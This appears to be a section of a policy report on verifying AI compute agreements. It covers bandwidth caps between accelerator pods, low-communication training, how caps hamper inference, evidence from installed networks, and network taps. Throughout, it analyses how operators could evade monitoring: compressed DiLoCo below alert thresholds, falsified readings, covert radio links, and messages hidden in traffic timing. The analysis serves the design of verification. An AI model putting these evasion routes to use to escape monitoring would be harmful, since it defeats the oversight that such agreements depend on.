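Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran a small test of the idea under Scher's supervision and reported it in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (July 2026). They rented two servers with two A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A program on each server recorded network traffic every 15 seconds, and most of their results are five-minute averages.

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
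|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B or a small MoE model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, during exchanges | 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating images | up to 700 KB/s |
| Answering text prompts with Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB/s |

Training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Image generation also produced far less traffic than training, though it had been a concern because images are much larger than text. Videos took so long to generate that the server sent the files at long intervals.

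The DiLoCo run was an attempt to avoid detection. The servers trained separately for 500 steps between exchanges, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still flagged the run because each exchange was a burst far above the 1 MB/s alert threshold.

A more careful evader would spread out the exchanges and compress them. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take about 83 minutes to send. If the DiLoCo run took as long, it averaged about 20 MB/s, so spreading out the exchanges alone would not be enough. Adding Covenant-72B's compression would cut the average to roughly 0.3 MB/s, below the threshold, if the test used 16-bit numbers. However, two A100s train slowly, and a pod of dozens of modern GPUs would have more updates to send per hour. The test therefore shows that basic DiLoCo is easy to detect, but not that every version of it is.

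Sarbakysh and Moskvin give several figures for the limit. They propose a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s, use 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) in the experiments, and add an alert for more than 2 GB in an hour, an average of 4.4 Mb/s. These figures are of the same order, but the differences affect which workloads pass. Image generation reached 5.6 Mb/s, which is within the 1 MB/s limit but over a limit of 1 Mb/s. They also estimate that a 72-GPU pod serving DeepSeek-R1 at full speed would exchange about 1.4 MB/s (11 Mb/s) of tokens, which is more than any of these limits.

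A larger gap is that the test ran the language model on a single server, which left out expert parallelism between servers and meant that only prompts and answers had to cross the network. In DeepSeek's 144-GPU decode group, each server of eight GPUs sends an estimated 140 GB/s of expert traffic to the others, about 50 times as much as the training runs in the test. A limit between individual servers would flag or block that service. Any workable pod has to contain the whole group of accelerators that a model's experts are spread across.

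### Ways around the limit

In the test, the monitoring software ran on the operator's machines, so an operator could easily falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge this and regard their software as a starting point that a company could adopt voluntarily after a few weeks of engineering. They say another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that uses a data processing unit (a programmable network card with its own processors) to limit each server tray's bandwidth. This separate hardware should be harder to tamper with than a program on the server.

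A limit also has to cover every route out of the pod. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how an operator could send data through the server's CPU instead of the chips' direct links. It also notes that the operator might need to compromise only a few devices to carry averaged gradients from one pod to another.

Low-communication training makes such a secret link easier to build. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 13.1 MB/s for each pod equals 105 Mb/s, well below the 500 Mb/s they give for a typical 5G phone connection. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

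Some training would not need a secret link. A developer can fine-tune a model within one pod. Reinforcement learning across pods is harder because the pods that generate answers need new parameters from time to time. At 1 Gb/s, sending a full copy of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 90 minutes. But sending the LoRA matrices from the earlier example, which are 512 times smaller than the full weights, would take about ten seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both reinforcement learning and LoRA to future work.

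### How high the cap has to be

In 2026, the company Lucid Computing proposed a cap a thousand times as high as the one Scher and Thiergart suggested. Its paper *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* treats each NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack as a pod and allows it 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute.

Part of the difference comes from faster chips. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack could process up to 450,000 prompt tokens per second for a model with 400 billion active parameters. The rest comes from the number of bytes per token. Text averages about four bytes per token, and Lucid triples this to allow for encryption and formatting.

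*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a still higher figure, an estimated 40 GB/s for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that streams 200 million tokens per second to users. That works out at 200 bytes per token, presumably because a streamed token travels in a message of its own. Scaled to 72 GPUs, the four estimates are:

| Estimate | Tokens per second per GPU | Bytes per token | Traffic for 72 GPUs |
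|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 313 | 2.1 | 48 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 10,000 | 2 | 1.4 MB/s |
| Lucid Computing, text | 6,250 | 12 | 5.4 MB/s |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* | 2,000 | 200 | 29 MB/s |

The highest estimate is 600 times the lowest, although all four describe a language model exchanging text with its users. An agreement could narrow the range by requiring a compact format for traffic under the cap and having a server outside the pod add the formatting. Images would still need more bandwidth. Lucid estimates 30 to 60 MB/s for a rack that reads mostly images, and sets its cap at about twice that.

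A generous cap helps the operator, but it also helps anyone who trains secretly. The next table shows the effect of four caps on training Llama 3.1 405B on 128-GPU pods, with and without the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart assume. Its figures are for GPUs that can compute while they communicate.

| Cap per pod | Slowdown, ordinary data parallelism | Slowdown, low-communication training |
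|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s (Scher and Thiergart) | about 1,000,000 times | 105 times |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 131,000 times | 13 times |
| 1 Gb/s (Lucid Computing) | 1,050 times | none |
| 1 GB/s (BIS) | 131 times | none |

All four caps would stop the training methods that were standard in 2023, but only the lowest would still be a strong deterrent if low-communication training works as well as Scher and Thiergart assume. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that fixed sets in general are likely to bring modest benefits in the near term, but that their long-term usefulness is increasingly doubtful as distributed training improves.

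### Pods too small for the next model

Lucid's design relies on memory limits as well as the bandwidth cap to counter low-communication training methods, most of which need a full copy of the model in every pod. A GB200 rack has 13.5 TB of accelerator memory, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Training a model ten times as large would take at least 480 TB, even at only eight bytes per parameter. No pod could hold that much, so the developer would have to split the model over many pods and send activations between them over the capped links.

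The design also makes it hard to send data to a particular pod. All requests pass through a router that assigns each one to a random pod, in a group of at least 100. Suppose a developer splits the 60-trillion-parameter model into 16 blocks of layers and uses the rack's CPU memory as well, so that each pod can hold one block. Lucid Computing then estimates the slowdown as follows:

1. Without a cap, the developer could train on 12,000 tokens per second for each pod in use.
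2. Each token has to cross the 15 boundaries between blocks twice, once forward and once backward. At 8 KB per crossing, after fourfold compression, this comes to about 0.25 MB.
3. Only one pod in 16 holds the block that a given activation needs. With random routing, the developer has to send everything about 16 times on average, or 3.9 MB per token.
4. A cap of 125 MB/s therefore allows about 32 tokens per second per pod, some 375 times fewer than without the cap.

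Lucid rounds this down to a slowdown of at least 350 times. Without the compression, the slowdown would be about 1,500 times. Lucid calculates that even 10,000 racks, with 720,000 GPUs in total, would need about four years for a training run of 10^27 operations.

These figures deserve caution because an AI research tool generated the appendix that contains them, and at the time Lucid had not built the design or had anyone try to defeat it. The arithmetic is consistent, and most of the assumptions favour the developer, but the result depends heavily on the router. If an operator could choose which pods sit behind which router, it could fill a whole group with pods that hold the same block, and random routing would no longer matter. Lucid estimates that the slowdown could then be as low as 25 times. It therefore wants auditors to regularly reassign pods to routers at random.

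The design protects much less against training models that do fit in a pod. Lucid does not aim to prevent such training within a pod, but expects the cap and the router to stop it from spreading efficiently over several pods. That seems too optimistic, because in DiLoCo every pod needs the same averaged update, so it hardly matters which pod the router picks. Lucid's formula gives no routing penalty when every pod can use the data.

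If eight racks trained Llama 3.1 405B together, with the same total number of tokens per step as in Meta's run, 100 steps would take about 30 minutes at the training speed that Lucid assumes. An update with 4 bits per parameter is about 200 GB, which a rack could send in 27 minutes at 1 Gb/s. The racks could therefore exchange updates while they trained and lose little time, provided that methods tested on smaller models work at this size. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about five days, compared with 40 days for a single rack with no outside connection.

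So Lucid's design could protect an agreement that bans models much larger than today's, but not one with a limit as low as the draft treaty's. The agreement's limit has to determine both the pod size and the bandwidth cap.

### Disaggregated serving under a cap

All of these designs assume that only prompts and answers leave a pod. This isn't true if an operator runs prefill in one pod and decode in another, since every request then sends a KV cache across the boundary. For DeepSeek-V3, the cache takes up 70 KB per token, several thousand times as much as the text. At Lucid's maximum prefill speed, a pod would have to send:

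450,000 tokens/s × 70 KB = 31.5 GB/s, or about 250 Gb/s

The 1 Gb/s cap would limit cache transfers to about 1,800 tokens per second, 0.4% of what the pod can process. Under a 1 Mb/s cap, transferring the cache for a single 32,768-token prompt would take five hours.

Raising the cap would undermine its purpose, because the slowdown shrinks in proportion. The table shows how much of Lucid's 350-fold slowdown would remain if the cap were just high enough for the cache. Only the cache size varies, while the prefill speed stays at 450,000 tokens per second.

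| Cache per token | Cap needed | Remaining slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 22 KB (Moonshot AI's hybrid model) | 79 Gb/s | 4.4 times |
| 70 KB (DeepSeek-V3) | 252 Gb/s | 1.4 times |
| 516 KB (Llama 3.1 405B) | 1,858 Gb/s | none |

If the cap were high enough to carry DeepSeek-V3's cache, a secret training run would take 40% longer than on an unrestricted network, which is hardly a deterrent. Even a cap set for Moonshot's small cache would leave little of the protection. In practice, prefill pods would usually run below their maximum speed, but the cap could not be much lower because an operator would want spare capacity for bursts.

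Setting a different cap for each direction might allow inference while still limiting training. KV caches travel only from prefill to decode, so an inspector could let a prefill pod send 250 Gb/s but receive only 1 Gb/s, and reverse those limits for a decode pod. Training requires every pod to send and receive similar amounts of data, whether activations and gradients or model updates, so the lower cap would still slow it. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for input and output, though for tokens rather than caches. However, the operator would have to give each pod a fixed role and could not use a shared KV store in the usual way, because pods both write caches to the store and read from it.

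### The cost of keeping everything in one pod

An operator's simpler response to a cap is to keep both phases and all the experts inside each pod. Expert traffic then stays on the rack's NVLink connections, and only text crosses the boundary. For many models this has little downside. LMSYS used a decode group of 72 GPUs for DeepSeek's model, the same number as in one rack. The operator can also separate the phases within the rack, using some GPUs for prefill and others for decode. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would take up 1.3 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB of memory, and NVLink could easily carry the caches between the two sets of GPUs.

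The largest models leave less memory for KV caches. One copy of Lucid's 6-trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, leaves 7.5 TB. If the model's cache were as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, this would be enough for about 3,300 conversations of 32,768 tokens. Separate copies for prefill and decode would leave at most 1.5 TB, enough for about 650 conversations, and decode would run in much smaller batches.

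The operator could instead run both phases on the same GPUs, losing the benefits of disaggregation. Based on the throughput gains that Forys and colleagues simulated, the same service would then need about 29% more GPUs for chat and up to 82% more for agents. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of an interconnect limit, because the simulations cover particular models and hardware.

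Random routing could add far more overhead than the cap itself. When a user sends another message, the router will almost certainly pick a different pod, which lacks the conversation's KV cache and has to process the whole text again. More than half of the input tokens in DeepSeek's 2025 service came from stored caches, so random routing would have more than doubled its prefill work.

The restrictions would affect agents most, because Lucid Computing also requires web searches, code and other tools to run outside the pod. Each result comes back as a new request to a random pod. In DeepSeek's coding tasks, a pod without stored caches would have to process the whole context of about 33,000 tokens at every turn, 77 times as many tokens as a pod with caches. At 450,000 tokens per second, it could start about 14 turns per second instead of roughly 1,050. Fetching the 2.3 GB cache from outside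 the pod would not solve this, because the transfer would take 18 seconds at 1 Gb/s.

Lucid notes that its router forces users to resend the full context, but counts this only as extra prefill when it sets the cap. An operator would avoid most of this overhead if the router returned each conversation to the same pod. But a developer could then use ordinary conversations to send activations to a chosen pod, and the slowdown in Lucid's example would fall from about 375 times to 24 times. The verifier therefore has to choose between letting agents run efficiently and protecting strongly against pipeline training.

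Operators also have to load new models into the pods, which would take more than 13 hours for Lucid's 6 TB model at 1 Gb/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator could first load the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them and pass them on at a higher speed. Since this transfer goes only one way, it would be of limited use for training.

Larger pods would ease several of these problems, but they would also help a developer who trains in secret. If each pod had two racks and twice the bandwidth, the 60-trillion-parameter model would fit in eight pods instead of 16. Activations would cross fewer boundaries, and each random request would be twice as likely to reach a pod that could use it. But by Lucid's formula, the training slowdown would fall from about 375 times to about 88 times.

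Google's TPUs are an extreme case because a TPU 8t domain has about 2,000 TB of memory, more than four times what the training run in Lucid's example needs. Capping bandwidth into and out of the domain would not slow that run, so inspectors would have to divide the domain into smaller pods by restricting the scale-up links inside it.

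## What an observer can infer from an installed network

Without a verified cap on bandwidth, an observer has to draw conclusions from the network the operator chose to install. Purchase records, inspections and traffic measurements each provide different information about that network.

### Purchase records, inspections and measurements

An order for networking equipment lists the NICs, the switches and their speeds. The number of back-end NICs per accelerator, multiplied by their speed, gives the bandwidth per accelerator. The number of switches gives a rougher idea of the network's layout. In a non-blocking fat-tree with two layers, each accelerator takes up three switch ports: one for its own cable, and one at each end of a cable from leaf to spine. A third layer adds another cable and two more ports.

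Suppose an operator buys 16,384 accelerators, each with one 400 Gb/s NIC, and switches with 64 ports of the same speed.

| Network | Ports per accelerator | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| One non-blocking network with three layers | 5 | 1,280 |
| One network with 7:1 oversubscription at the top layer | about 3.3 | about 840 |
| Eight separate non-blocking networks of 2,048 accelerators | 3 | 768 |

An order for 1,280 switches would suggest a non-blocking network. The orders for the network with 7:1 oversubscription and for the eight separate networks are hard to tell apart, since a few dozen spare switches could account for the difference. Yet Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a network with 7:1 oversubscription, while the eight separate networks have no links between them for exchanging gradients.

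An inspector can settle the question by counting the cables between the switch layers, but the answer may not last. Engineers can run new cables to unused ports, and the optical circuit switches in Google's TPU systems can change connections without anyone moving a cable.

The endpoints of measured traffic can help separate training from mixture-of-experts inference, which the average volume at each NIC doesn't do. Expert traffic stays within a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators, whereas gradient exchanges link replicas across the whole cluster. Readings also have to be frequent enough to catch short transfers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin took one every 15 seconds, and they point out that an operator could fit them between readings as long as the hourly total didn't set off an alert.

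Outsiders learn much less. Harack and colleagues expect satellite images and intelligence work to reveal a country's activities in broad outline, such as its investment in computing and power, but not what its computers are doing. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. Neither the chip count nor the user's identity shows how many of the chips were training models.

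### Six uses compared

The next table compares six uses of a data centre. "Expected" means that the use gives an operator a good reason to install the feature or normally produces the traffic. An operator may still install a feature for other reasons, such as resale.

| Use | At least 400 Gb/s per accelerator | Over 10,000 accelerators on a nearly non-blocking network | Regular exchanges among thousands of accelerators |
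|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pretraining | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Serving with experts spread over 8-GPU servers | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| Serving from 72-GPU racks | Uncertain | Not expected | Not expected |
| Reinforcement learning | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Research experiments | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Serving small models | Not expected | Not expected | Not expected |

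Each network feature associated with frontier pretraining has exceptions. Ironwood TPUs have only about 100 Gb/s each, Meta's network was oversubscribed, and low-communication training exchanges data occasionally instead of constantly.

Operators serving models from 72-GPU racks don't need a fast back-end network for expert traffic, but NVIDIA's standard design includes one, so it is uncertain whether they will buy it.

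Reinforcement learning is uncertain in all three columns because the accelerators that generate answers and those that update the model may share a cluster or be at separate sites. A shared cluster may have fast NICs throughout, while a site that only generates answers may have none. The number of accelerators on one large network depends on how many update the model, which could be a thousand or tens of thousands. Traffic is also ambiguous, because reinforcement learning sends new parameters to many replicas at regular intervals, and an inference operator loading a new version of a model produces much the same pattern.

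Research experiments vary even more. A small experiment fits in one server, but developers also test ideas at larger scales before a final training run, often on the same cluster and network. Dozens of unrelated jobs may exchange gradients within their own small groups. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, add that experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, which all interrupt traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left experiments out of their tests and warn that experiments may look different from both production training and production inference.

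### A hypothetical calculation

A feature that is common at training sites is good evidence of training only if it is much rarer at other sites. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer knows of 1,000 AI sites, of which 200 do large-scale training and 800 do inference. Suppose also that 95% of the training sites and 70% of the inference sites have a fast back-end network, and that 90% of the training sites and 30% of the inference sites have a nearly non-blocking network that joins more than 10,000 accelerators.

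| What the observer finds | Training sites | Inference sites | Probability of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Fast back-end network | 190 | 560 | 25% |
| No fast back-end network | 10 | 240 | 4% |
| Large, nearly non-blocking network | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| No such network | 20 | 560 | 3% |

Finding a fast back-end network barely changes the estimated probability that a site does training, because most sites with one do inference. The absence of a fast network changes the estimate more. A large network is better evidence of training, but a site with one is still more likely to do inference.

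A large, nearly non-blocking network usually has fast NICs as well, so finding fast NICs too adds almost no evidence that the cluster is for training. An observer who treated the two findings as independent would put the probability of training at about 50% instead of 43%.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Feature | Changed assumption | Probability of training if present | If absent |
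|---|---|---|---|
| Fast back-end network | 5% of inference sites have one | 83% | 1% |
| Fast back-end network | 90% of inference sites have one | 21% | 11% |
| Fast back-end network | 70% of training sites have one | 20% | 20% |
| Large, nearly non-blocking network | 10% of inference sites have one | 69% | 3% |
| Large, nearly non-blocking network | 60% of inference sites have one | 27% | 6% |

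The first row resembles conditions when people began to treat a fast back-end network as a sign of training. In the third row, many training sites have no such network, for example because they use large TPU domains. The network is then equally common at training and inference sites, so its presence does not help an observer tell them apart.

These percentages describe only operators who aren't trying to deceive anyone. A developer who knew inspectors were looking for a fast network could choose a design without one, so clearing a site because it lacks the network is riskier than the 4% suggests.

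### Evidence for the assumptions

Developers' spending gives some idea of how common training is. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and about $2 billion on inference. Using press reports, Epoch AI derives figures for Anthropic in 2025 of $4.1 billion for R&D computing and $2.7 billion for inference. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it for R&D and an estimated less than a third for serving customers.

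But R&D includes much more than training a new model. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of R&D computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which a model generates by ordinary inference. Experiments tend to use accelerators less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

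For OpenAI in 2024, the share of "training" in all computing spending could therefore be about 7%, counting only final runs, or about 70%, counting all R&D. If the share of sites were the same, the hypothetical results would change as follows:

- with 7% training sites, a fast back-end network gives a 9% probability of training, and a large, nearly non-blocking network gives 18%
- with 70% training sites, they give 76% and 88%

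The second line is probably too high, because sites that run only small experiments would have large networks less often than the example assumes. An agreement that bans large training runs needs a definition between the two, since some experiments and unreleased models would exceed its limit.

The spending figures also don't describe a typical site. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. The split can also change quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

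The percentages for networks have weaker support. Epoch AI's data on chip users combines R&D with inference and counts computing power by developer, not by site or type of network. Evidence from individual systems is also inconclusive. DeepSeek's service had 400 Gb/s per GPU, but the same servers also did training. Juniper's inference design relies on a front-end network, but it is a test system and doesn't show what operators install.

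Suppliers sell the same equipment for training and inference, which is one reason to expect fast networks at many inference sites. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a unit of 32 servers and 256 GPUs made by Supermicro as typical for both uses. That makes 70% plausible, but it is still a guess. A real estimate would need a representative sample of sites with known networks and uses.

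### A change of use without new equipment

An installed network shows what the operator can do with a site, but even a perfect estimate of the site's current use could soon be out of date. The operator can switch from inference to training by starting different software, as DeepSeek did at night.

A site can also get new users. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which built data centres for its own AI work, now rents some of the capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. These customers may use the machines differently without changing the network.

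Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025 went to running Claude on the platforms of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. A developer may not control such machines and so may be unable to redirect them to research. An inspector therefore needs to know who decides which jobs run, as well as what the network can carry.

A switch from inference to training doesn't have to last long to matter. If 10,000 GPUs each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, they reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 69 hours. An operator who trained for eight hours a night would reach it in nine nights. An inspector who visited once a month, during the day, might see only inference.

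### Taps on the network

A verifier needs a continuous record of what the site does to detect such a change. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Network taps could help because they copy traffic without interrupting it, so a verifier can later check the contents as well as the volume.

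Cankaya's taps, like the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, record time-stamped hashes, which are short codes that identify the data without revealing it. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the operator must supply the matching data to a secure cluster for checking.

Cankaya estimates the initial cost of taps in three places, as a share of the cost of the data centre:

| Place | What the taps capture | Cost |
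|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Prompts, answers and instructions from the operator | less than 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, and models as servers load or save them | about 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links of the back-end network | Gradients, activations and KV caches | about 0.2–1.5% |

The boundary costs little because little data crosses it. A 256-GPU unit serving DeepSeek's model would generate about 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, nearly all of which is formatting, that is 0.77 Gb/s, or about 600 Gb/s for a site with 200,000 GPUs. Even allowing for 100 times as much traffic, Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost only $885,000. By comparison, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion.

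The back-end network carries far too much data to record in full. A single 256-GPU unit could exchange more than 200,000 Gb/s with other units. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every optical link between units to divert 5% or 10% of the light. A switch would then connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. This would capture about 0.01% of the traffic and cost roughly $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million.

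Such a small sample could still reveal large-scale training. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, the GPUs together send about 206,000 GB of gradients per step, so the recorders would capture around 20 GB every six seconds if all the gradients crossed tapped links. The operator would not know in advance which transfers the recorders would capture.

The splitters also weaken the signal. Many links within a unit use a cheaper type of fibre that can tolerate little loss of light, and replacing their optical components in an existing data centre could cost about 1% of the data centre's total cost. Based on measurements from Meta's data centres, Cankaya expects even a small loss of light to cause more link failures, which are a serious drawback for training jobs.

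Optical splitters don't work on the copper cables inside a rack such as the GB200 NVL72. Tapping those cables would require help from the makers of the switches or other components, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. Google's large TPU domains leave a bigger gap in coverage, because a frontier training run could finish without any traffic crossing a tap between domains.

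For those systems, the verifier would have to rely on taps at the site boundary and on the storage network. An operator might try to hide messages in the timing or formatting of permitted traffic. Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second could cross the boundary this way, though nobody has tested this on real traffic. At that rate, secretly sending out a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years. However, the same rate would carry about six tokens per second at 17 bits per token, which is enough for a slow conversation with a secret model inside the site.
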